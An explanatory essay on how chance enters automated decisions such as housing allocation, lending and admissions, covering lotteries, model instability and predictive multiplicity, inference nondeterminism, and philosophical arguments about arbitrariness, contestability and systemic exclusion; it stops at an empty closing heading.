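# Randomness, fairness and accountability in automated decisions

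## What it means for an automated decision to be random

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or prepares so fully that an official only has to confirm it. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, banks to approve loans, and health services to pick patients for extra care. Many of these systems return the same answer whenever they receive the same facts, as people tend to expect, but some depend on chance. Sometimes a public body uses chance deliberately. *Separate Random Number Generation from Correlated Sources* (2014), which proposes an open method for picking lottery winners by software, gives two examples: New York has run lotteries for affordable housing, and Beijing for car licence plates. In other cases nobody planned for chance, and an office may discover it only when it runs the same applications through the same model twice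 and gets two different lists.

The decision subject, the person the decision is about, may object that luck should have played no part in it. She may ask for a reason and learn only that the result came from a random draw, or want to appeal and not know what to appeal against. How strong these objections are depends a good deal on where chance entered the decision and whether anyone chose to use it. The questions are when a decision that depends on chance can still be fair, what reasons the decision-maker can honestly give for it, and how the decision subject can challenge it.

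### A housing office with 25 homes

Suppose a housing office has 25 homes and 100 eligible families. A model, meaning a program that has learned from past records, scores each family's need from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest need.

The example is invented, but real offices work in similar ways. In Los Angeles, homeless people answer a questionnaire that gives them a score from 0 to 17. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the housing authority used to rank people by that score but now uses it only to decide who is eligible, partly because white clients tended to score higher than others. The main simulations in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) use the same ratio as the invented example, one place for every four people.

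For simplicity, suppose the 100 scores run in even steps from 0.01 to 1.00. The office could act on them in several ways.

Under a strict ranking, the system gives the homes to the 25 families with the highest scores. The family at 0.76 gets one and the family at 0.75 does not.

A lottery allocates something by a draw, using chances that someone has set in advance. The draw is the random event that settles the outcome, such as a computer generating a number. In an equal lottery, the chances don't depend on the scores, and every family has the same chance, here 25%.

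Under a weighted lottery, a family with greater need has a higher chance of being drawn. In Jain and colleagues' version, the office draws one family at a time, and a family's chance in each round is its score divided by the sum of the scores still in the pool. The scores add up to 50.5 at the start, so the family at 0.75 has a chance of 0.75/50.5, or about 1.5%, in the first round. Over all 25 rounds its chance is about 36%, compared with about 37% for the family at 0.76, about 45% for the family with the top score, and about 6% for a family at 0.10.

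With an unstable model, the office means to apply a strict ranking, but the scores change from run to run. A family that scores 0.76 in one run may score 0.73 when a clerk repeats it. Some families would win in more runs than others, so in a sense they all have chances here too. But nobody chose those chances or knows what they are.

### The parts of a decision

All four versions of the office start from the data on file about a family: income, number of children and nights without shelter. The model turns the data into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write this as a rule in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*: the decision is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the features on file, p̂ for the model's estimate of a probability (that a borrower will repay, say) and τ for the cut-off.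 The tilde indicates that the file may differ from the person's true circumstances, and the hat indicates that the estimate may differ from the true probability. A decision can therefore go wrong because of an error in the file or the model. It can also go wrong when both are sound, since a borrower with a high salary and few debts may still default after an accident.

A bank can fix τ at some number and lend to everyone above it, but the housing office has 25 homes to allocate, so its cut-off is the 25th highest score. Each family's result therefore depends on the scores of the others. If the office corrects an error in one family's file and that family moves up, another family may lose its place.

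A draw can replace the cut-off, as in the equal lottery, or be combined with the score, as in the weighted one. When a computer performs the draw, it usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called the random seed. The same program produces the same numbers every time it runs with the same seed, and different numbers with a different seed. An office that keeps the seed can replay the decision, which means running it again with the same inputs, model and seed and checking whether the result matches. So families can be unable to predict the result of a computer lottery even though the office can reproduce it exactly afterwards.

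The remaining parts are the reasons the office gives the family, the record it keeps, and the appeal, in which someone reviews the case and can change the result. These parts depend on one another. Without a record of the data, the model version and the seed, nobody can reproduce the decision, and whoever hears the appeal has little to review. A sound draw also doesn't correct earlier errors. If the office has recorded two children for a family that has four, a weighted lottery will run correctly and still give that family the wrong chance.

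### Three kinds of chance

The word "random" covers three situations that people often confuse. One is a lottery that someone chose deliberately. Its odds are public, or can be made public, and the office running it can defend or change them.

Another case is a model whose output varies between runs. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real files from homeless services in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The researchers had two small language models compare households two at a time and say which was in greater need, combined the answers into a full ranking, and then repeated the whole process. The rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship between the orders, was between 0.03 and 0.48. When the researchers ranked the same households by the official questionnaire scores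 and broke ties at random, the correlation never fell below 0.98.

Some of that instability may come from the method, because each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs. In the follow-up paper *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) found that two runs agreed more as the number of comparisons per household grew. The models in both studies are also far weaker than the best models of 2026. The St. Louis figures therefore illustrate what an unstable ranking looks like, but they are a poor guide to how unstable a current system would be.

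Instability can also be very slight. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a model, its records and its cut-off fixed and changed only the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Of 204,204 decisions, 41 flipped on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. A decision can flip this way only if its score is very close to the cut-off, which for the office means the families around 0.75 and 0.76. Outputs vary at all because of how language models pick their words and how computers round numbers.

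In the remaining situation, the model gives a family the same score, 0.71, every time. But the office could just as well have adopted another model, equally accurate overall, that would have given the family 0.79, enough to get a home. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models disagree about particular people. Chance, or something close to it, entered when someone chose one of the models. Rerunning the decision cannot reveal this, because every rerun uses the model the office chose.

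How much the models disagree has to be measured. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons have used for over 15 years to estimate the risk that a person will reoffend. They found many models of similar accuracy, but these agreed about individual prisoners substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether disagreement between models affects the outcome when a human official makes the final decision.

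An unstable model does not seem to be an adequate substitute for a designed lottery. Jain and colleagues make a similar argument about human inconsistency. Judges often disagree with one another and with their own earlier rulings, but nothing makes this variation follow the strength of people's cases, and social bias can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

### Repeatable and well reasoned

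A decision is arbitrary, in the sense used here, if no good reason supports it. This has little to do with whether the decision is repeatable. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes arbitrariness as inconsistency from arbitrariness as lack of reasoning, and gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies the rule consistently, it is a bad rule because sneaker colour doesn't help anyone win races.

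Getting the same result does not prove that the reasons were good either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a comparison of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced the decisions of one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history, a difference applicants could not have detected from the outcomes alone.

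*Can LLMs Rank?* contains a more extreme case. A method could always report that family A is needier than B, B needier than C, and C needier than A, and always print the same final list. It would pass any test of repeatability, but its comparisons contradict each other and cannot support the list. Another method could shuffle the families at random and then report every comparison in line with the shuffle. Its comparisons would never conflict within a run, but the next run would produce a different list.

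A random outcome can also follow from a well-reasoned rule. If two families are in the same need and one home is left, the office has a reason to draw lots, because it knows of nothing that would justify preferring one of them. It can state the rule and the chances and explain why it chose them. But it can explain why one family won and the other did not only by pointing to the number drawn. One of the harder questions about lotteries is whether that is enough for the family that lost.

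### Fairness before and after the draw

Procedural fairness concerns how an office reaches its decisions, for instance whether it applies the same rule to everyone and hears what people have to say. Distributive fairness concerns who gets the homes, and whether the allocation matches a relevant standard such as need, desert or equality.

A fair procedure does not always produce a fair outcome, and the philosopher John Rawls distinguished the ways the two can be related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry explains his distinction with a coin toss before a game. Neither team has a claim to start, so there is no right answer apart from the toss, and the result is fair because the toss was. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right answer, and the procedure usually but not always finds it. A criminal trial, which should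 convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, is an example. If all 100 families were in equal need, they would be like the two teams. If their needs differ, there is a right answer, and ranking them with a fallible model is more like a trial. Much therefore depends on how far the office can trust small differences in the score.

Whether a lottery is fair also depends on when one assesses it. Before an equal draw, every family has the same 25% chance, but afterwards 25 families have a home and 75 do not, including some whose need is just as great. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry discusses the common view that fairness means treating like cases alike. If the families' needs are equal, the lottery meets that standard before the draw and breaks it afterwards. The office could make the outcomes equal only by leaving the homes empty, which would help nobody.

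Under a strict ranking, the families at 0.76 and 0.75 have unequal prospects as soon as the model has scored them, and unequal results as well, although a gap of 0.01 may be no more than noise. The weighted lottery makes their prospects nearly equal but leaves their results unequal. Philosophers disagree about whether fair prospects can make up for unequal results. John Broome, for example, holds that a chance of getting a good partly satisfies a person's claim to it, where a claim is a reason of fairness why the good is owed to that person in particular.

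### Accountability and contestability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision, including by explaining it and correcting it if it was wrong. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, software makes this harder because the decision can seem to come from no one. A random draw can make it even harder, since an official can blame the number drawn. But officials can still answer for choosing the rule, setting the chances and running the draw.

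The office is accountable for procedural regularity, among other things. This requires it to announce one rule beforehand and apply it in the same way to everyone. A lottery can easily meet this requirement, but an unstable model makes it harder. The office may truthfully report that it put every family through the same program, but the list will depend on which run it treated as final. Unless the office decided in advance which run would count, a clerk who disliked the first list could run the program again.

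Contestability is narrower than accountability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing information that gives a decision subject a sufficient basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from justification, which concerns whether using the model is defensible for the whole population, and from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview has recourse. Recourse is an odd thing to offer when decisions are based on need, because the advice would be to become needier.

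According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while a person who contests it does not. They hold that three kinds of evidence can oblige a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards: a wrong entry in the file, a relevant fact that the office left out and that would have changed the result, and equally well-supported models that disagree about the person. A family that lost under a strict ranking could use any of these, but a family that lost an equal lottery is in a different position, because its circumstances did not affect the draw once the office had accepted it as eligible. It can still dispute whether the office admitted the right families, whether the chances were as announced, and whether the draw took place as the office claims.

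## How chance enters decisions that no one meant to randomise

Chance can affect which families get homes even when a housing office means to apply a strict ranking. It can enter when developers train a model, when a language model samples words, and when a server rounds numbers. The wording of an application and the order in which a prompt lists the possible answers can have a similar effect.

A family cares most about whether the yes-or-no decision changes. A model may word its explanation differently every time and still return the same decision, so the number of different texts is a poor guide to how many decisions would change.

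### Training

Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a set of past cases. Parts of this process are random. A neural network, for example, usually starts from random numbers and goes through the past cases in a shuffled order, so training it again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model. The developers also choose which past cases to use. One team may use last year's records and another the last two years', and there may be no good reason to prefer either.

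Such models can be equally accurate and still disagree, because accuracy is an average. If two models each misjudge 10 families out of 100, and no family is misjudged by both, they disagree about 20 families although each is right 90% of the time. The statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001 how many different models can be about equally accurate, and called this the Rashomon effect. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun formally analysed the resulting disagreements, known as predictive multiplicity, in 2020.

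*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* compared two models that predicted which applicants a selective US university would admit. Both were built in the same way and used the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Given one successful and one unsuccessful applicant from an earlier round, the one-year model scored the successful applicant higher about 87% of the time, and the two-year model about 88%. Admissions staff saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points, and their scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range. The mean score was 5.48 under both models.

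The 73% figure overstates how many yes-or-no decisions would differ. Two models can make almost the same prediction for an applicant and still give scores of 5 and 6. The university admitted 5.44% of applicants, so if it had admitted them by score alone, the models could have disagreed about at most 10.9% of applicants. In that worst case, though, the two models would have admitted entirely different people. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes in who applied from one year to the next. The models date from 2022 and used decision trees, a standard method for tabular records, so the figure applies to that kind of scoring tool and not to the language models of 2026.

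### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how much the less likely tokens get a chance. If the model gives token i the probability p(i) at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

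p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose an office asks a model to answer "eligible" or "refuse", and the model puts 60% on "eligible". At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "eligible" rises to 69%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 55%. At temperature zero, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should be "eligible" every time.

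If the model answers with a single word, the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it answers "eligible". That is 48% when p is 0.6, 9.5% when it is 0.95 and about 2% when it is 0.99. Two runs on a clear case will therefore usually agree, even at a temperature of 1. The formula is harder to apply when the model writes out its reasoning first. Each randomly chosen word becomes part of the text the model continues from, so an early difference can change the probability of the final answer.

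Users cannot always lower a model's temperature. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had its temperature fixed at 1. In a check of 82 gradings, most of them on scales with several levels, two runs of Luna gave the same verdict on 71, about 87%. The sample is small, but a difference on about one grading in eight would matter to an office that runs each case once.

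### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to zero. That setting removes the random choice of words, so many users expect identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to changes in the number of requests that a server handles together.

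Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after adding each 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token. The graphics processor divides long sums among its many cores and then combines the partial results. How it divides them depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server is processing at the same time. Providers group requests to keep their hardware busy, so batch size rises and falls with demand.

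When the batch size changes, the processor may add the same numbers in a different order, and the results may differ in their last digits. Usually this has no visible effect, because one token is far more probable than the others. But if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first. The software then picks a different token, and the model continues from a different text.

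Thinking Machines found that a server's answers vary mainly because of the other requests it is handling, not because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, as was commonly thought. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the result was identical to the last bit every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers again. But a housing office controls only its own requests, so a family's score could depend on how many other people were using the service in the same second. Nobody would record that number in the family's file.

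To measure the effect, the company sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to an open-weight model with the temperature at zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The company attributed much of the slowdown to software it had not yet tuned.

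The experiment shows that temperature zero does not guarantee repeatable output, but it compared texts rather than decisions, and both birthplaces in those texts are correct. A model could describe a family's circumstances in 80 different ways and still make the same recommendation each time.

### Wording and the order of options

Chance can also enter through details of the input that should make no difference. An applicant could easily have phrased the same facts differently, and a programmer usually has no particular reason to list "approve" before "refuse". The computer itself adds no chance here, and the same wording may give the same answer every time.

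Much of the recent evidence concerns decision models, which became prominent in September 2026 when the company TypeSafe introduced one called Jev. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer rather than writing text, and the user can compare that probability with a cut-off. This makes such models attractive for sorting large numbers of cases, and it lets researchers see how close each case was to the cut-off.

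Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked 14 decision models to choose the better of two answers to a question, showing them each pair in both orders. On one benchmark, swapping the order changed 7.7% to 12.9% of the strongest models' verdicts and 38.6% of the verdicts of the weakest, a small model that runs on a laptop. Subramanian averaged the results from the two orders to reduce the problem, which required asking every question twice.

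Some of these changes would have happened without any swap, so a test needs a comparison with exact repeats. *Prism-1* (2026) makes this comparison for two commercial decision models. When a question was repeated exactly, the answer changed in 1.3% of cases for Jev and 0.7% for Mercury Decide. When the list of options was varied instead, the rates rose to 4.7% and 7.6%.

Changes of this sort can leave a model's accuracy the same. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about contracts, such as whether the recipient may copy confidential information. They asked each of 30 questions alone and then alongside others, three times under each condition, which gave 90 comparisons per model. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B changed 9 of its 90 answers when it could see other questions. Four became right, four became wrong and one moved from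 one wrong answer to another, so the model scored 68 out of 90 both times and a check of accuracy alone would have missed the changes. The model's answers to all the questions behind those nine changes also varied when the request stayed the same, so some of the changes were probably ordinary run-to-run variation.

### How often the decision changes

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how much wording affects a decision about money. Two language models each rewrote American consumers' real complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, which combined the writer's age, home area, education and social status. The models were told to keep every fact. Three systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money, and a payment. The main test used 72,000 rewritten texts, made from 1,000 complaints that had not been used to design the study.

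The table compares the three systems on whether they recommended a payment. Its last column is calculated from the figures Priest reports. GPT-4o-mini recommended payment for 8.6% of the texts, and two styles of the same complaint got different decisions 3.8% of the time. The chance that a given style is recommended for payment and another is refused is half of that, 1.9%. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives 22%, the chance that a complaint recommended for payment in one style would be refused in another.

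| System | Two styles of one complaint get different decisions on payment | Complaints on which the 36 styles do not all get the same decision | Chance that a complaint paid in one style is refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 11–19% |

A rate of 3.8% looks small because most complaints get no payment, whatever their wording. Wording matters a good deal more for complainants who do get one.

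The social cues in the writing explained little of this. Styles that suggested an older, better educated or richer writer did slightly better, but on the main test the gap in payments was under half a percentage point for every system. For Jev, consistent effects of the writer's apparent background accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the variation came from the choice of rewriting model and the particular phrasing, and about 12% came from the order of the options and run-to-run noise.

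Priest also checked whether the rewriting had altered the facts. Two other models found changes that could reasonably affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewritten texts. But when Priest excluded the suspect texts from a sample of 40 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Real changes in the facts affected all three systems far more than style did.

One remedy is to rewrite every complaint in one plain style before deciding. This nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education and status groups, but it did not make decisions on individual complaints detectably more stable. A majority vote over three standard styles lowered the disagreement rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%. The two GPT models are well behind the best systems of 2026, so these rates may not apply to those systems.

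Repeating the same request changes fewer decisions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) asked each model the same questions three times. Each model gave the same answer all three times on between 92.3% and 100% of the questions. Jev's accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 88.3%, but its answers varied on 24 of 1,273 questions. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev five times over a set of graded chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts flipped at least once. Subramanian sent about 50 requests twice to each of five commercial services. Four gave the same verdict both times on every request, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. One of the services also returned identical probabilities both times for every request, so by late 2026 a buyer could find repeatable systems.

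Decisions seem to change between runs mostly in close cases. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), models scored software scripts for signs of poor design, with a cut-off of 0.5. The paper reports 49 cases in which labels differed across three runs, each with at least one score between 0.4 and 0.6.

When Subramanian repeated requests, the average change in a probability was at most 0.039 and the largest change was 0.111. A change of that size can flip a decision only if the score was already close to the cut-off, so a family at 0.20 in the housing office has little to gain from another run. The number of flipped decisions therefore depends on how many scores are close to the cut-off as well as on the model.

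A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues asked four models one question about each of 93 further contracts, 12 times per model. Jev gave the same answer all 12 times for 84 of the questions, more than any other model, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time for 76 questions, and 6 of those answers were wrong. Repeating a request helps an office find cases close to the cut-off, but agreement between the runs does not confirm that the answer is right.

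### Compared with human inconsistency

People are inconsistent too, and a common argument for using models is that they judge more evenly than officials working under time pressure. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *From Judgments to Issues*, using a language model, DeepSeek V3, to list the legal issues that Italian tax courts had decided and the laws and cases cited for each. Identical inputs produced different results even though they set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed.

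The researchers ran the system twice on 50 judgments. One run found 78 issues and the other 83, with 63 in common. Their agreement, measured by the F1 score (twice the number of shared items divided by the total number on both lists), was 78.3%. Two experts with doctorates in tax law, working separately on 20 of the judgments, scored 88.1%. The gap was much wider for citations, where the two runs scored 73.2% and the experts 97.1%. On 7 of the 63 shared issues, the two runs had no citation in common.

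The comparison probably favours the experts. They had written their guidelines together and practised on other judgments first, and they listed citations for identically worded issues, while the system's wording of an issue could differ between its two runs. The system's figures also come from its raw output, before a filter removed invented citations. DeepSeek V3 was a cheap model even when the researchers chose it. A list of issues does not decide a taxpayer's case, but an official who relied on one could be working from different law depending on the run.

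People with less preparation agree much less. Rao and Callison-Burch used six sets of texts that several people had rated, including essays by language learners and conversations with chatbots. A person's rating exactly matched the rounded average of the others' ratings between 51% and 73% of the time, depending on the set.

The human figure isn't directly comparable with Luna's 87%, though it looks worse, because it measures one rater's agreement with a group of others, whereas Luna's measures one model's agreement with itself. The closest human equivalent to Luna's test would be the same person rating the same essay twice. The raters and the tax specialists were not deciding anyone's case, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much judges or housing officials vary.

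### Whether the variation reaches the final decision

Many organisations use a model's score only as advice and leave the decision to a person. If that person ignores small differences in the score, chance in the model may never affect the applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a test of this during a university's 2022 admissions round. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. The officers did not know which model had produced the score.

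The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and the draw determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower one. Applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. It was also close to zero among the applicants with the best prospects of admission, those who had received a 9 or a 10 from at least one model.

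The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter, and even the estimated effect of 0.42 points would raise it by about a tenth. The choice of model did not have a large effect on admissions, but it may have had an effect that mattered to some applicants.

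The score was also only advisory. Officers read essays and recommendation letters alongside it, and the university used it to direct their attention, never as a cut-off. The experiment cannot show whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it weight but ignored small differences. Either way, officials with less time or discretion might follow a score more closely. The paper cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges tended to give longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. It also cites an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people overseeing an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

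## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person refused

Suppose a quirk in the data that developers happened to use causes a lender's model to refuse a loan to a woman who would have repaid it. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that this single refusal does not wrong her, and that the moral problem begins when many lenders make the same mistake about the same person. They limit the argument to fields such as hiring and private lending, where nobody prescribes the criteria that decision-makers must use.

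### What "arbitrary" might mean

An applicant who calls a refusal arbitrary may mean that it was unpredictable. People need to plan, and erratic employers make that difficult, but Creel and Hellman find no general right to a predictable employer. An applicant who spent time applying because of the advertised qualifications may have a claim, though it rests on her reliance or on an implied promise. Even so, they doubt that an employer would wrong three interviewees who fit her advertisement if she realised that she had misunderstood what the job needs and hired someone with different strengths.

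The applicant may instead mean that no rule constrained the decision. Creel and Hellman reply that this complaint hardly fits an algorithm, which is a rule and gives the same result for the same inputs. Their reply is less convincing now that language models can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, so an applicant may now be right that no fixed rule decided her case.

She may also object that the rule was too complicated to understand. Creel and Hellman agree that explanations help keep race and sex out of decisions, tell people what to improve, and let a borrower point out that the bankruptcy in her file never happened. But none of these benefits depends on a right to a comprehensible rule.

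They think the most plausible complaint is that the decision was unreasonable, and they ask whose purposes a good reason would have to serve. A lender might refuse a loan to protect the public from a wave of defaults, to protect the borrower from ruinous debt, or to make more money. If the lender had a duty to the public or the borrower, the wrong would be breaking that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary would add nothing. That leaves the lender's own aims, so on this account a decision is arbitrary if it does not serve those aims.

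### A duty to serve one's own interests

On that definition, one mistake does not make a decision arbitrary. Every method of choosing borrowers leads to some mistakes, and a lender can reasonably accept them if it knows of no better method. The woman would have to show that another method would have served the lender better across all its applications. She would also have to show that the evidence supported this when the lender chose its method, because a lender who follows good evidence acts reasonably even if the evidence turns out to be misleading.

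If she can show all this, her complaint is that the lender owed her a duty to do what would probably benefit the lender itself. Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. A lender should consider her interests, but that does not oblige it to pursue its own profits efficiently.

They use discrimination to show that whether a decision is arbitrary is a separate question from whether it wrongs the person refused. An employer who refuses someone because of his race wrongs him, even if race happens to predict something the employer cares about and the refusal therefore serves the employer's aims. Rules against irrational decisions may still help to expose bad motives, because an employer who has to give a sensible reason finds it harder to hide a racist one.

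Creel and Hellman treat a lottery in much the same way. A lender can have a reason for holding one, such as believing it is the fairest way to choose, while a lender whose model is merely unstable has no such reason. By their argument, the second lender has still only chosen a poor tool, which is bad for business but does not wrong the applicant.

The argument is convincing against a duty to be efficient, but a refused applicant may not need such a duty to have a complaint. A lender that keeps using a model it has good reason to think is broken is careless about something that matters a great deal to her. Creel and Hellman could answer that she is then wronged by the carelessness, not the arbitrariness. That would be consistent with their view, but she would still have a legitimate complaint about a single refusal.

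### Treating like cases alike

A person refused a loan might stop demanding a better method and point instead to a neighbour with the same income and debts who got one. The principle that one should treat like cases alike seems to give her a complaint even if the lender owes her nothing else.

On one of the two readings Creel and Hellman distinguish, the principle requires a decision-maker to apply its rule consistently, which software usually does. If a clerk follows the model on some files and ignores it on others, the actual procedure includes both the model and the clerk, and the complaint is again that no rule constrains the decisions.

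The principle that like cases should be treated alike could instead restrict what the rule says. Here Creel and Hellman rely on the legal scholar Peter Westen, who argued in 1982 that whether two people count as alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a factory needs widget makers, and a short woman applies along with a tall man who makes widgets just as well as she does. The factory has no reason to distinguish between them, but a men's basketball team would. If the factory's software picks her and passes him over, it treats like cases differently. But that only means the software is worse than it could be at finding widget makers, which Creel and Hellman have already argued does not wrong him.

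Westen's article started a long dispute among legal scholars. Even if he was right that whether two people are alike depends on a purpose, it matters who sets the purpose. A factory owner sets her own, so an applicant has little standing to complain when she serves it badly. A public housing office must allocate homes according to need, a purpose it did not choose for its own benefit. If two families are in equal need and the model scores one 0.76 and the other 0.75, the office has failed in a duty it owes to both.

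### Public bodies, punishment and respect

The argument therefore doesn't cover the housing office. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the law often requires governments, unlike companies, to have a rational basis for their decisions because a government has a monopoly over many important decisions, and a person it refuses cannot go to another decision-maker. This is close to Creel and Hellman's concern about many lenders using one model. A family that the only housing office in a city refuses is shut out after one decision, so Creel and Hellman's reasoning about scale supports a duty on the office not to decide arbitrarily.

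They also make an exception for criminal justice, where the stakes for the defendant are so high that courts have a duty to be accurate. Jain and colleagues, who favour lotteries for scarce goods, exclude criminal justice because defendants do not compete for a limited supply of acquittals. A court has to find out whether each accusation is true, and a random verdict would be unfair whatever the odds.

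Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan disagree more directly with Creel and Hellman about private companies. They expect that few people would tolerate an employer or lender who decided by tossing a coin. They think this is because respect requires anyone making an important enough decision to be able to justify the method to the people affected. They doubt that the chance to apply elsewhere reduces this burden much. They add that inconsistent decisions make it hard for people to plan their lives. Creel and Hellman acknowledge people's interest in being able to plan but do not treat it as a right.

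The coin toss is a weak test case because an employer who tosses a coin at the start ignores everything the applicants have submitted, which looks like contempt for their effort. A coin toss does not show the same contempt if the employer has read every application carefully and still can't separate two candidates. The appeal to respect is therefore a stronger objection to careless methods than to chance itself.

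### When every decision-maker refuses the same person

Arbitrary patterns get into models partly through overfitting, where a model treats coincidences in its training data as general truths. Creel and Hellman imagine a data set in which the few graduates of one college all happened to be terrible employees. A model trained on it could mark down every later applicant from that college. A graduate can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but she may find no work in her field if most employers use it.

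Buying from different suppliers may not prevent this. Suppliers often train on the same data, because large, good data sets are expensive and few are public. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that US researchers building medical models drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Exclusion from a whole field of work or credit does serious harm, and Creel and Hellman hold that anyone who causes it needs a justification. Someone whose model relies on accidents in its data has no such justification. A model that works well at least serves the employer's aims, but that may not justify a great harm. Arbitrariness therefore matters indirectly in their account, and even a well-reasoned model could wrong people if it shut the same ones out everywhere.

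The systemic exclusion rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses. Jain and colleagues define it by a formula that amounts to

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢₘ),

where n is the number of people, m is the number of decision-makers, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if decision-maker j refuses person i and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if all m decision-makers refuse the person.

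Suppose 100 people apply to three employers, and each employer accepts 25 of them. If all three use the same model with the same cut-off, they accept the same 25 people, and all three refuse the other 75% of applicants. If each instead holds its own lottery with equal chances, an applicant's chance of being refused by all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

| Offers a person receives | One shared model | Three independent equal lotteries (average) |
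|---|---|---|
| None | 75 people | about 42 people |
| One | 0 | about 42 |
| Two | 0 | about 14 |
| Three | 25 | about 2 |

The employers make 75 offers either way, but the lotteries spread them over about 58 people. If the employers cooperated so that nobody got two offers, only 25 people would be left without one. The share of people without an offer also doesn't reflect who deserves one, and these lotteries would accept the worst applicant as often as the best.

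### If the number of jobs is fixed

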